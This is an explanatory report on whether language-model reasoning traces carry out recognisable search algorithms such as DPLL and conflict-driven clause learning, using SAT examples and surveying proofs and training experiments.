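# Do the reasoning traces of language models implement recognizable search algorithms?

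## What search algorithms do, and what would count as finding one in a trace

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is called the model's trace, or chain of thought. A trace on a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, and much of it is material that a textbook solution would leave out, such as failed attempts, checks, second attempts, and doubts about those second attempts.

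In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described one way of training such a model, which it used to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It gave an ordinary language model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers could be checked, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning stood between the required markers, but not on how the reasoning went. Training then made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In one trace the model breaks off its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. The company also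 trained the model's successor, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-sounding style, so some of that model's turns of phrase may come from the examples.

A passage like that resembles a search algorithm at work, but a model that has only learned to imitate search could produce much the same text. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) compared a trace from OpenAI's o1 with a synthetic one generated by a tree-search procedure, and found abrupt jumps, returns to earlier points and repeated steps in both. They explicitly declined to claim that o1 runs a tree search while it answers. They guessed that its training data had contained examples of search and that its output resembled them. Telling whether a model is searching or imitating search therefore requires a fairly exact definition of search.

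### Search as a tree of choices

SAT, short for satisfiability, is a convenient place to get that idea, because its rules are exact and anyone can check each step. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals with "or" (∨), and a literal is a variable or its negation (¬). A clause holds if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is true if all its clauses hold. In 3-SAT, a version that researchers often use for experiments, every clause has three literals. Here is a small formula with five variables:

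1. ¬a ∨ ¬x ∨ y
2. ¬a ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬a ∨ x ∨ y
4. ¬a ∨ x ∨ ¬y
5. b ∨ c
6. ¬b ∨ ¬c

Clauses 5 and 6 share no variables with the other four, and together they require exactly one of b and c to be true. Of the 32 possible assignments to the five variables, 8 make the formula true.

A search can build a solution one piece at a time instead of going through the 32 assignments one by one: it assigns a value to a, then to b, and so on. Each stage is a partial solution, and linking each partial solution to the one it extends produces a search tree, whose root is the empty assignment. Everything that follows from one choice, such as making a true, is a branch. A dead end is a partial solution that cannot be extended to a full one. Making a true is a dead end in this formula, because clauses 1 and 2 then rule out x being true and clauses 3 and 4 rule out x being false. But no clause is broken yet when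 only a has a value, so the search detects the dead end only later, and most of the work of searching comes from that delay.

*Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of an artificial intelligence textbook, defines a search strategy as the order in which a search removes paths from the frontier, the set of paths it has found but not yet extended. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before turning to another, and needs to keep only its current path in memory. Breadth-first search looks at all partial solutions of one length before any longer one. Every solution to a SAT problem lies at the bottom of the tree, so a plain breadth-first search of this formula would build all 16 assignments to the first four variables before completing any assignment to the whole formula.

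When that path fails, the search backtracks, returning to an earlier partial solution and trying a different choice there. Usually it returns to the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative. Backjumping means going back past several choices at once, to one that caused the conflict. Pruning means ruling out a branch without exploring all of it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for what to try next, such as preferring variables that occur often in short clauses. A complete search with a bad heuristic still gives a correct answer, but it can take far longer.

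Some writers use "search" much more broadly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) applies it to any process in which both the next step and when to stop depend on intermediate results. This is a sensible way to explain why models benefit from writing steps down, since one pass through a network has a fixed number of layers and can't run longer when a problem needs it. But long division also meets this definition, even though it never tries an alternative. Comparing traces with the classical algorithms requires the narrower sense, in which the process chooses between alternatives and goes back to earlier choices.

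This report also has to set aside systems in which ordinary software does the searching. In Tree of Thoughts, as *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes the method, breadth-first or depth-first search determines which model call is made on which state. A programmer supplied that algorithm, so there is no need to look for one. The open question is whether a single model writing a single trace, with no such program around it, implements a search algorithm.

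### DPLL: depth-first search with forced moves

DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, dates from the early 1960s. It adds unit propagation to depth-first search. When all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the clause can hold only if the remaining literal is true, so the solver sets it without guessing. This may leave another clause with only one unassigned literal, so the solver continues until nothing more follows or some clause has only false literals. A clause with only false literals is a conflict, and the solver backtracks. If propagation ends without a conflict, the solver guesses a value for an unassigned variable and propagates again.

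Suppose the solver branches on a, then b, then x, trying true first each time. Making a true leaves at least two open literals in every clause, so it forces no other variable. Making b true forces c to be false through clause 6. Making x true forces y to be true through clause 1, which makes every literal in clause 2 false. The solver backtracks and makes x false. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. Both values of x have failed, so the solver returns to b, makes it false, and repeats the same steps for x.

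| Conflict | Guesses in force | Set by propagation | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a true, b true, x true | c false, y true | 2 |
| 2 | a true, b true, x false | c false, y true | 4 |
| 3 | a true, b false, x true | c true, y true | 2 |
| 4 | a true, b false, x false | c true, y true | 4 |

Only then does it make a false. The first four clauses hold at once, and the rest is easy.

Conflicts 3 and 4 repeat conflicts 1 and 2. The value of b made no difference, but DPLL keeps no record of why a branch failed, so it can't use that fact. If there are k pairs like b and c, each unrelated to everything else, and the solver branches on all of them before it reaches x, it meets the same two conflicts under every combination of their values. That makes 2^(k+1) conflicts, or 2,097,152 for twenty pairs.

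The University of Washington's *CDCL* course notes list three weaknesses of DPLL, and the example shows them all. The algorithm learns nothing from a conflict, it backtracks one level at a time, and it picks its variables without regard to what has happened so far. The choice of variables matters a great deal. Had the solver branched on x before b, plain DPLL would have met two conflicts and not four. (Some versions of DPLL also look for variables that occur with only one sign. Here a occurs only in negated form, so such a version would make it false at the start and meet no conflict at all. The example leaves that rule out to keep the mechanism in view.)

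### What conflict learning adds

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) extends DPLL by deriving a new clause from each contradiction. CDCL runs as follows on the same formula, with the same order of guesses.

At decision level 1, the solver decides that a is true. At level 2, it decides that b is true, and propagation makes c false. At level 3, it decides that x is true, clause 1 makes y true, and clause 2 fails. So far the solver has done the same as DPLL, except that it has also recorded which clause forced each value set by propagation. These records form an implication graph, which shows which assignments led to which.

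Next, the solver analyses the conflict by working backwards through the notes. The clause that failed is ¬a ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y, and y was true because of clause 1, ¬a ∨ ¬x ∨ y. The two clauses contain y with opposite signs, so the solver can combine them by dropping y and joining what remains, a step called resolution. The result is ¬a ∨ ¬x, which means a and x cannot both be true. The analysis stops here because only one literal in the result, ¬x, belongs to the current level. The solver then adds ¬a ∨ ¬x to the formula as a learned clause.

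The solver then backjumps to the second-highest decision level among the literals of the learned clause. Here x belongs to level 3 and a to level 1, so the solver returns to level 1 and discards its guess about b. The variable b does not occur in the learned clause, so it had no part in the failure.

At level 1, with a still true, the learned clause immediately makes x false. Clause 3 then makes y true and clause 4 fails, which is the second conflict. Combining clauses 3 and 4 gives ¬a ∨ x, and combining that with the learned clause gives ¬a, which proves that a is false in every solution. The solver returns to level 0, where there are no guesses, makes a false permanently, and finishes without another conflict. The total would still be two conflicts with twenty unrelated pairs or with a thousand. More generally, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' lecture notes *Conflict Driven Clause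 Learning (CDCL)* describe the method as exponentially more powerful than DPLL in proof length.

Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008) explain in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* that a learned clause is derived from existing clauses by resolution, so adding it never removes a solution. In *Practical SAT Solving*, Iser and Schreiber (2026) give three properties of every learned clause: it follows from the formula, unit propagation alone can confirm that it follows, and the formula does not already contain it or a shorter version of it. To confirm that a clause follows, a program assumes the clause is false and propagates until a contradiction appears. A program can check for the same three properties in a constraint that a model has written in English.

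The conflict count, however, is a poor way to recognize the algorithm. DPLL with a luckier order also meets two conflicts here. So does a solver that backjumps but stores nothing, since it can go straight back to a once both values of x have failed because of a. An efficient trace might reflect conflict learning, backjumping, or a good choice of where to start.

Solvers also restart from time to time. They clear all their guesses but, according to Marques-Silva and colleagues, keep the learned clauses. Xiang and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking seemed to do something similar, often going back to the beginning. In their example, it solved the problem correctly and then produced a new solution from scratch. "Let me start over" marks a restart in the solver's sense only if something from the earlier attempt shapes the later one.

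### Four levels of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can support the claim that a trace implements a search. From weakest to strongest, they are the trace's wording, its structure, its effect on the answer, and the network's internal computation.

Wording is the easiest evidence to study. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where a DeepSeek model reconsiders, and a program can count them in seconds. Finding them rules out only a trace that goes straight to its answer without any expressed doubt. The word list in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) includes "actually", "instead of" and "rather than", all of which also appear in sentences where the model isn't reconsidering anything. "Wait" alone makes up 87% of the matches in the list's reversal category. The paper describes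 the count as a surface measure that has not yet been validated against human labels, and uses it only to compare conditions.

Asking an annotator to judge the passage is of limited help because the definitions are loose. The annotation prompt in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) defines backtracking as any point where the model gives up or corrects an idea, a calculation or an approach and adopts a new one. Fixing a multiplication slip fits that definition, but it isn't backtracking in a search tree, since there was no second option to return to. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that shifts in the middle of a trace are rare and generally go with lower accuracy. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found, on one of its measures, backtracking in at least 93% of correct traces and 99.8% of wrong ones on AIME 2024 problems. The two papers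 almost certainly count different things, and loose definitions probably explain part of their disagreement.

To gather structural evidence, a researcher reconstructs the search tree from the trace, working out which partial solutions it visits, which one each extends, and in what order, and then compares the tree with what a known algorithm would do. This keeps expressions of doubt from being mistaken for backtracking when the trace does not return to an earlier partial solution. *TsuGO* (2026) turns traces on life-and-death problems in the board game Go into trees with a time stamp on every node. For closed models it has to use summaries, because the developers do not expose the full text. The results still depend on how backtracking is defined. *TsuGO* defines it as a jump to a candidate move that the trace has already visited. A depth-first search that exhausts each candidate before going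 on to the next never returns to an earlier one, so by this definition it does not backtrack between candidates, although in the classical sense it backtracks every time it moves on.

A trace can have the structure of a search even if that search did not produce the answer. The model may have settled on its answer early, or reached it by a route that never appears in the text. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In games of four-in-a-row, the depth of a model's written search explained nothing about how well it played after controlling for breadth, so the model did not seem to act on its lookahead. That result is a correlation, and a direct test has to intervene. Nwadike and colleagues describe changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. In the example,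 one could alter the line that reports the conflict under x true and see whether the model still moves to x false. A weaker check is to compare the first answer in an unedited trace with the final one. *First Try Matters* (2025) did this, averaging over eight models, and concluded that "the first try matters". If the first attempt already settles most of what the model gets right, the reconsidering that follows may look like search but contribute little to finding the answer.

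Success at the level of effect shows that the trace is not pure decoration, but it does not settle which computation the network performs. A model could respond to an altered line by recalling how similar solutions usually continue, without internally representing a partial assignment or a dead end. Only a study of the network's internal activity can rule that out. For DPLL, the study would need to find internal states that track which guesses are in force, others that register a conflict, and a process that chooses where to backtrack to. Changing those states should change where the search goes.

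These grounds are ordered from weakest to strongest, but a system can meet the last without meeting the first. Latent reasoning models, for example, do their intermediate work in internal states and write none of it down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer such a model favoured at each internal step. It counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three steps in a row and a different answer later did the same and became the final one. This happened in 32% of cases, without any written sign such as "wait". But internal evidence also has to match a particular algorithm, and switching between a few possible answers is very different from searching a tree of partial solutions.

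### A test for conflict learning

Plain backtracking is an easy criterion to meet. Conflict learning is a stricter one that readers can check in the trace. After a contradiction, the trace must contain a constraint that follows from the problem itself, not merely from the guesses in force at that moment. That constraint must later prune a different branch from the one that produced it.

Suppose a model working on the formula above has made a, b and x true and found that y would need both values. It might write "wait, that's wrong, let me try x false". DPLL would do the same, and the sentence records nothing the model could use later. It might instead write "so x must be false". That is a constraint, but it does not follow from the problem, because four of the eight solutions have x true, and a model that held to it would miss all four. It might write "so a, b and x cannot all be true". This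 does follow, but because it mentions b, it is of no use once b is false, and the model would have to discover the same conflict again. The University of Washington notes make the same point about solvers, that a clause built from every guess is valid but weak. The only one of these traces that passes is one in which the model writes "so a and x cannot both be true" and then, when it comes to b false, skips x true for that reason.

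Each condition rules out another explanation. If no constraint appears in the text, a model that avoids an old mistake may just have chosen a good order. If the constraint does not follow logically, using it to prune is an error, though it can look efficient until it removes the solution. A constraint that never prunes anything has no effect on the search. The constraint must also come from a conflict. If the model read it off clauses 1 and 2 before trying anything, that is ordinary deduction. Copying a clause from the problem does not count either, because of Iser and Schreiber's third property.

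Passing the test is evidence only about the trace's structure. To find out whether the sentence about a and x affects the model's later steps, one could delete it, let the model continue from there, and see whether it now tries setting x to true while b is false.

The phrase "Wait, that's wrong" meets none of the conditions on its own. It states no constraint, so a program has nothing to verify, and the phrase cannot be used to prune later branches. It does not even show that the model backtracked, because the model might next return to an earlier choice, correct a sum or restate the same idea in different words.

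The distinction between a trace that records a search and one that only resembles one could, if it holds up, help developers who hope to monitor reasoning models by reading their traces. If a trace records a search, it is worth investigating when the model drops a branch without finding a contradiction, states a constraint that does not follow, or gives an answer from a part of the tree that the trace never entered. If the trace only resembles a search, these gaps may mean nothing. In the data from *The Shape of Overthinking*, revisions continued later in wrong traces than in correct ones, which hints that a trace's structure carries some information.

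Finding a classical algorithm in a trace would also help with forecasting, because we can calculate how many steps such an algorithm takes on a given problem. Suppose a model searched exactly as DPLL does and used 30 tokens on each conflict. With ten unrelated pairs in the formula, it would write about 61,000 tokens of conflicts, just within the 65,536-token limit that DeepSeek-AI set for DeepSeek-R1-Zero late in its training. With eleven pairs, it would need twice as many and exceed the limit. A model that learned from its conflicts would need 60 tokens for them in either case.

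## Can a language model carry out search in writing? A proof and training experiments

Those token counts rest on the assumption that a language model can run DPLL in its trace. It can, at least if someone works out its weights by hand instead of training it. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, proved that for any number of variables p and clauses c, there is a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that decides every 3-SAT formula up to that size by writing out a search. It has only 7 layers, and its number of weights grows no faster than p².

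Earlier proofs had shown that transformers can imitate a Turing machine, a general model of a computer, so it was not very surprising that some trace could carry out a search. But those constructions use at least one token for every step of the machine, and a reader would struggle to recognize a search in the result. The network of Pan and colleagues writes out the search itself, with a guess, the values that follow from it, a marker for backtracking, and then another guess.

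### A network built to search

The network represents each clause as a list of 2p zeros and ones, one per literal, with a 1 for each literal the clause contains. It represents the current partial assignment by a similar list, with a 1 for each literal that is not yet false. Multiplying the two lists slot by slot and adding the results gives the number of literals in the clause that could still be true. If that number is zero, the clause conflicts with the assignment. If it is one and the remaining literal has no value yet, unit propagation sets it to true.

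In the same six-clause formula, with a, b and x true and c false, clause 1 has one live literal left, y, and clause 2 has one, ¬y. If the network writes y, the count of live literals in clause 2 drops to zero, and the next token is the backtrack marker.

The network checks all the clauses at once. An attention head, the part of a transformer that looks back at earlier text, compares the current position with all earlier positions simultaneously. Here the heads compare the assignment with every clause and put almost all their weight on the clauses that matter, such as those with the lowest count. A single pass through the network therefore finds a conflict anywhere in the formula, and the longest possible trace does not depend on the number of clauses.

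The network then chooses its next token by checking conditions in order of priority. If every clause has a true literal, it writes that the formula is satisfiable. If some clause is a conflict, it backtracks if there is a guess left to undo, and otherwise writes that the formula is unsatisfiable. If neither condition holds, it writes a forced value if there is one, and a new guess if there isn't.

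The network finds the current assignment by adding up the literals written since the last backtrack marker, so the trace has to restate the part of the assignment it keeps each time it backtracks. This makes the trace longer, but it puts everything the next step needs in one place. Trained models have trouble when a trace does not do this.

The proof guarantees an answer within p·2^(p+1) tokens for a formula with p variables, which is about 42 million tokens for 20 variables. Pan and colleagues wrote a tool that turns a program into transformer weights, built the network with it, and ran it on 102,000 random formulas with 4 to 20 variables. It decided all of them correctly, and the traces stayed within 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables. The exponential worst case comes from DPLL, which the network follows faithfully and which keeps no record of why a branch failed. Pan and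 colleagues attribute it to the NP-hardness of SAT, but NP-hardness alone does not imply exponential length.

The theorem describes a family of networks, not one network that handles every formula. A larger p requires a wider network with more precise weights, because attention only approximates the exact counts. The weights were also set by hand rather than trained. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to better predict the next token in the examples. The proof doesn't show that this process gets close to the hand-built solution, and many other settings of the weights might fit the same examples while computing something else.

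### What training finds

Pan and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers, with 70 and 160 million parameters, on half a million formulas with DPLL traces. They trained some models on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and others on formulas with 11 to 15. On new formulas of the same sizes, the models correctly determined satisfiability more than 99% of the time. Between 86% and 99% of their traces, depending on the data, followed the rules of DPLL at every token. One test set consisted of pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal, with one formula satisfiable and the other not, so the models could hardly have relied on surface statistics.

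On formulas with more variables than in training, accuracy fell sharply. Unfamiliar variable names do not explain the fall, because the training data shuffled the names so that all twenty appeared. The authors see the fall as support for their theory, in which the size of the network depends on p. The fall is compatible with the theorem, but the theorem does not predict it, because it proves only that a network of a certain size is enough, not that a fixed network must fail beyond some size.

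Researchers had already trained models on written searches. Stream of Search (Gandhi et al., 2024) trained a model on written-out runs of several algorithms, including depth-first and breadth-first search. Searchformer (Lehnert et al., 2024) used runs of A*, which always extends the path with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance to the goal. On planning puzzles, Searchformer's models beat models trained only on solutions.

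Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, applied the idea to pretrained models and to proofs in English. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could prove almost nothing at first. After training to imitate A\* traces and then reinforcement learning, the larger one reached up to 93.5% accuracy on a standard set of logic problems. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much bigger model, reached 79.6% when given worked examples in its prompt.

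On problems with larger search spaces, models trained to imitate Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores more because it uses no estimate of the remaining cost, solved the most. Models trained to imitate A* with a perfect estimate solved relatively few, though efficiently. The traces don't include these estimates, so the model has to work them out internally, which Opedal and colleagues suggest is hard when the space is large. In the reinforcement learning stage, rewarding any correct proof generally gave the highest accuracy, while rewards based on A* led to somewhat lower accuracy but fewer wasted steps. These experiments don't test backtracking, because an unhelpful deduction in these proofs is still true and the model never has to retract it.

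### Written search against repeated guessing

A model could also make many independent attempts instead of searching. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two approaches on hard 9×9 Sudokus and on Countdown, a game of combining four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained small models from scratch. The backtracking models learned from complete depth-first searches, including the wrong turns, while the direct models learned from only the successful path in each of the same searches. At test time, a backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. A direct model made multiple independent attempts, and the problem counted as solved if any of them was right.

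Qin and colleagues matched a single long trace and multiple attempts on the number of arithmetic operations. Matching them on tokens would have been unfair because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so computation grows faster than the length of the trace. For a trace of T tokens, each layer uses a fixed number of operations per token plus an attention term proportional to T(T+1)/2, and n attempts use n times as many operations as one. By this formula, a single 4,096-token trace from their 17-million-parameter Countdown model takes about 39% more operations than eight 512-token attempts.

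With equal compute, the direct models did better on Countdown and the backtracking models did better on Sudoku. The comparison favours the direct models in one respect, because a perfect check picks out the correct attempt and its compute isn't counted. When the researchers instead chose the most common answer among the Countdown attempts, the direct model did about as well as it did with a single attempt, partly because the correct attempts were divided among different solutions.

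Qin and colleagues give two reasons why learning to search can hurt. One is that the model copies the search it is trained on. Their depth-first search used a pruning rule that sometimes discarded the solution, and it solved only 57% of the Countdown problems. The model trained on it made many mistakes before solving the problems where the search had also made many, and making the model larger did not help. The direct model solved most of its problems within ten attempts. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies improved the backtracking model, but not enough to overtake the direct one.

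The other reason is that writing out every step may discourage a model from doing part of the work internally. The researchers cut one step from the end of each search path in the training traces, so that the model had to look one move ahead without writing it down. It then solved 124 of 200 test problems, up from 102 and about as many as the direct model, but it failed on 19 problems that the original model had solved.

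The search used as the teacher did much better on Sudoku, solving about 98% of the puzzles. The search tree is also far deeper, since a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, while a Countdown solution takes three operations. A fresh guess has to fill every cell correctly at once, whereas a search can keep the part that worked. To test whether depth explains the difference, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown problems end to end, which shrank the direct models' lead and in some cases reversed it. Filling in ten more cells of each Sudoku narrowed the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, though the smaller models showed no clear trend.

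The result most relevant to reasoning models came from reinforcement learning. The researchers continued training both Countdown models on the same problems, but rewarded only correct solutions. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the test problems, more than the depth-first search it had learned from. Its pattern of mistakes also became less like that search's, so it had evidently stopped copying it. The direct model solved just over 40% on its first attempt, a large improvement, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them hardly helped.

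In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues make a more sweeping criticism of training on search traces. They argue that such a model imitates search only superficially, because it can add text but never revise what it has written. The construction by Pan and colleagues shows that this can't be right in principle, since a model can get the same effect as erasing by writing a marker and restating the assignment. Yang and colleagues instead trained a model to write a special token after a bad step. A program then removes the step and the model tries again. On Countdown, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 73.5% of problems this way, against 28.6% for a single answer from a model trained on optimal solutions. But it solved 70.7% even when the program never let it go back. Most of the gain seems to come from drawing 32 samples and dropping those the model flags as bad, and very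 little from going back.

### The state or the path that led there

A depth-first search should backtrack when it hits a contradiction, however it got there. More generally, its next step should depend only on the current partial assignment and the alternatives left to try. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained on search traces behave this way.

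The researchers trained a transformer of about 6 million parameters on 5,000 solver traces for 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables. Ordinary software handled unit propagation, reported conflicts and carried out the jumps. The model chose the variables and their values, and decided when to backtrack. The researchers then collected 28,420 pairs of moments with the same written state but different earlier steps. The model's preferred action was the same in only 71% of the pairs. On graph colouring, another constraint problem, the figure was 89%.

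Their remedy, Selective State Attention (SSA), hides earlier steps from the model, which can read only the problem and the record of the current step. If position numbers also restart at every step, identical states must produce identical decisions, and in the paired test they did so every time. The table gives the share of formulas each model solved, first with the whole trace in its input and then with only the problem and the current state.

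| Model | Training data | Whole trace | Current state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 5,000 full traces | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Transformer with SSA | 5,000 full traces | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Standard transformer | 100,000 single states | not tested | 93.0% |
| Simple network without attention | single states | not tested | 99.2% |

The third row shows that a standard transformer can learn the rule from isolated states. When trained on full traces, it relies instead on other clues that happen to predict the next action during training. Randomly dropping earlier steps from the training data, or keeping only the last three, left the solve rate below 4% when the model was given only the current state. Phua and colleagues attribute the 28.9% for SSA to position numbers beyond the range the model was trained on.

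It also matters where the information is in the trace. In a depth-first walk through a tree, a model must know which children of a node it has already visited. If this record is scattered along the trace, the model must retrieve every item correctly, and Phua and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly as r^k, where r is the chance of retrieving one item correctly and k is the number of children. Even with r at 99%, the model would handle a node with 100 children correctly only 37% of the time. Listing the visited children in the current step solved the problem. The hand-built network of Pan and colleagues avoids both difficulties because it restates the assignment after every backtrack and reads nothing between the formula and the last marker.

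These models are far from being solvers. None of them solved more than a negligible share of the formulas without the supporting software, and simple hand-written rules solved every formula when combined with that software. SSA only helps a model react to a contradiction that propagation has already exposed, and attempts to teach the model to predict dead ends earlier did not help.

Conflict learning complicates this, because a learned clause holds information from an abandoned branch and should affect later decisions. Hiding the old steps would also hide the clause, unless the model or a program copied it into the current state. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that keeping a little history helps. In its system, a program erases a failed branch when the model backtracks. On 4×4 Sudokus, models did better when the program left a short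 note of what had failed and why, which helped them avoid repeating the mistake.

In the same study, including failures in the training data greatly improved performance on a task where the model has to find its way through a graph while seeing only the exits from its current node. A model trained only on successful paths solved 3.8% of these graphs. A model also trained on its own failed branches, each labelled with the right place to return to, solved 76.5%. Nearly half of its backtracks returned exactly to the choice that had caused the failure.

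### A search that would not transfer

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) reports a persistent failure to train language models to solve cryptarithms, short equations in which symbols stand for digits. The code changes from puzzle to puzzle, the operator signs also have hidden meanings, and the numbers may run backwards. Patel's backtracking program answers about 71% of the puzzles, and in about a quarter the examples leave the answer ambiguous. Patel fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on the program's searches, written out in eleven different trace designs, but its accuracy stayed between 1% and 7%. Reinforcement learning didn't help, because almost no attempt earned a reward, and three other models trained on the same traces got at most 4%.

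Patel then checked 7,566 lines from the traces to see where they went wrong. On lines that eliminate a candidate, the arithmetic was right 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of line, but the conclusion followed from the arithmetic only 16% to 57% of the time. In one trace, the model worked out that 6×4 ends in 4, the digit it needed, but finished the line with "none matches". That phrase had always been true where it appeared in training, and the model learned to write it without learning when it applies. In another design, the model returned to an attempt it had already made in 69% of the traces, with no record of having tried it.

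In a follow-up experiment, Patel put some or all of the digit code in the prompt. Accuracy was 3% with none of the code, 4.8% with half and 57.1% with all of it, on 42 puzzles. Patel concludes that a model can learn a written procedure only if every step follows from the ones before it, without trial and error. With the whole code in the prompt there is nothing left to search for, so the experiment shows that the search was the obstacle, but not that written search is unlearnable in general. The models of Pan and Qin are evidence against that broader claim.

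Patel's account of the winning entry in the competition that supplied the puzzles also points to a narrower claim. That model memorized a catalogue of 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, each with a short list of possible readings. It then ran a small depth-first search in its trace to see which reading fitted the other equations. This is still a search, which memorization makes short enough to write out, although Patel describes the method as memorization and verification rather than search. The negative result comes from one benchmark, with one training run per setting and a limit of 7,680 tokens. It is good evidence that training a model on narrated long searches can teach it only to imitate the narration.

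A different task in the same competition suggests that the author of the traces matters. The model had to discover a rule for transforming strings of eight bits, and it reached only about 5% accuracy with traces written by Patel. In a separate run, Patel trained a model that already solved 53% on its own successful attempts, which raised its accuracy to 68%. Patel thinks the written traces worked poorly because an author who knows the answer can't help skipping the step where the search happens.

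### Learning to analyse conflicts

None of the searches so far includes clause learning, the feature that separates CDCL from DPLL. *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning* (Hyner, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on traces from a basic CDCL solver. The models had 9.5 million parameters and a vocabulary of 88 tokens. The training set contained 1.2 million traces from formulas with 5 to 15 variables, split equally among the solver's main loop, unit propagation and conflict analysis, which produces the learned clauses. The table shows how often a model trained on all three reproduced the solver's trace exactly.

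| Procedure | 5 to 15 variables | 16 to 25 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Main loop | 99.6% | 87.7% |
| Unit propagation | 96.9% | 65.0% |
| Conflict analysis | 94.3% | 47.1% |

Conflict analysis was learnable, but it held up worst on larger formulas. A model trained on conflict analysis alone did no better there, falling from 95.3% on smaller formulas to 40.4%. Length may explain part of the drop, since the average trace grew from 2,333 to 3,858 tokens and the models' limit was 4,096. Errors also add up over a run. A typical larger formula needs about nine conflict analyses, and a smaller one about four. If errors were independent, roughly one larger formula in a thousand would get through all its analyses without a deviation, compared with nearly four in five smaller ones.

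Exact match counts a valid clause as wrong if it differs from the solver's, and it does not show whether the model would have solved the formula. The models also had help with memory: whenever a model output a request for the current assignments, the clauses or the reasons behind a forced value, a program inserted them into the text. A clause that matches the solver's is a genuine learned clause, but the model did not have to keep track of it, because the program stored it and showed it again on request. A reasoning model that has only its own trace must keep track of learned clauses without this help.

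### Models that nobody taught to search

These experiments are strong evidence that a language model can learn to search in writing. They don't establish whether reasoning models actually do so, because a model such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero may not have been trained on anything like a solver's trace.

The nearest comparison is the reinforcement learning experiment by Qin and colleagues. Rewarding correct answers led a model that already knew how to backtrack to search better than its teacher. The direct model received the same reward and got better at guessing. If the same holds at a larger scale, what a reasoning model does after reinforcement learning depends on what it learned before. A large pretrained model has been trained on human problem-solving, with its false starts and corrections, and on code and textbook material about search. None of the experiments here shows which of these it draws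 on.

The failures are also hard to generalize to commercial reasoning models. Most of the models in these experiments are thousands of times smaller, and many were trained only on puzzles. If a 9.5-million-parameter network breaks down at 16 variables, that is little evidence of where a large pretrained model would break down.

Models trained for these experiments are much easier to study because researchers know which algorithm they are meant to follow. Pan and colleagues could check every token against DPLL because they had chosen that algorithm. With a reasoning model, nobody knows which algorithm to check against, or whether there is one. Its trace may switch between methods or leave out steps that the network carries out internally, as the Countdown model did once its training traces skipped a move. A gap in such a trace could be a mistake or a step the model did not need to write down.

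## What reasoning models write when they solve satisfiability problems

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers use public algorithms that a model's reasoning trace might implement, such as DPLL and conflict learning. Anyone can work out what these algorithms would do on a given formula and compare that with what the model wrote. Researchers also know which formulas are hardest for solvers.

### Where 3-SAT is hard

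A program makes a random 3-SAT formula by fixing the number of variables and drawing clauses at random. How hard the formula is to solve depends mostly on the number of clauses per variable. Each clause with three different variables rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions on average. With ten variables, the average is about 71 solutions for 20 clauses, 3 for 43 clauses and 0.02 for 80. As the number of clauses per variable increases, large formulas change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.27, while small formulas change more gradually.

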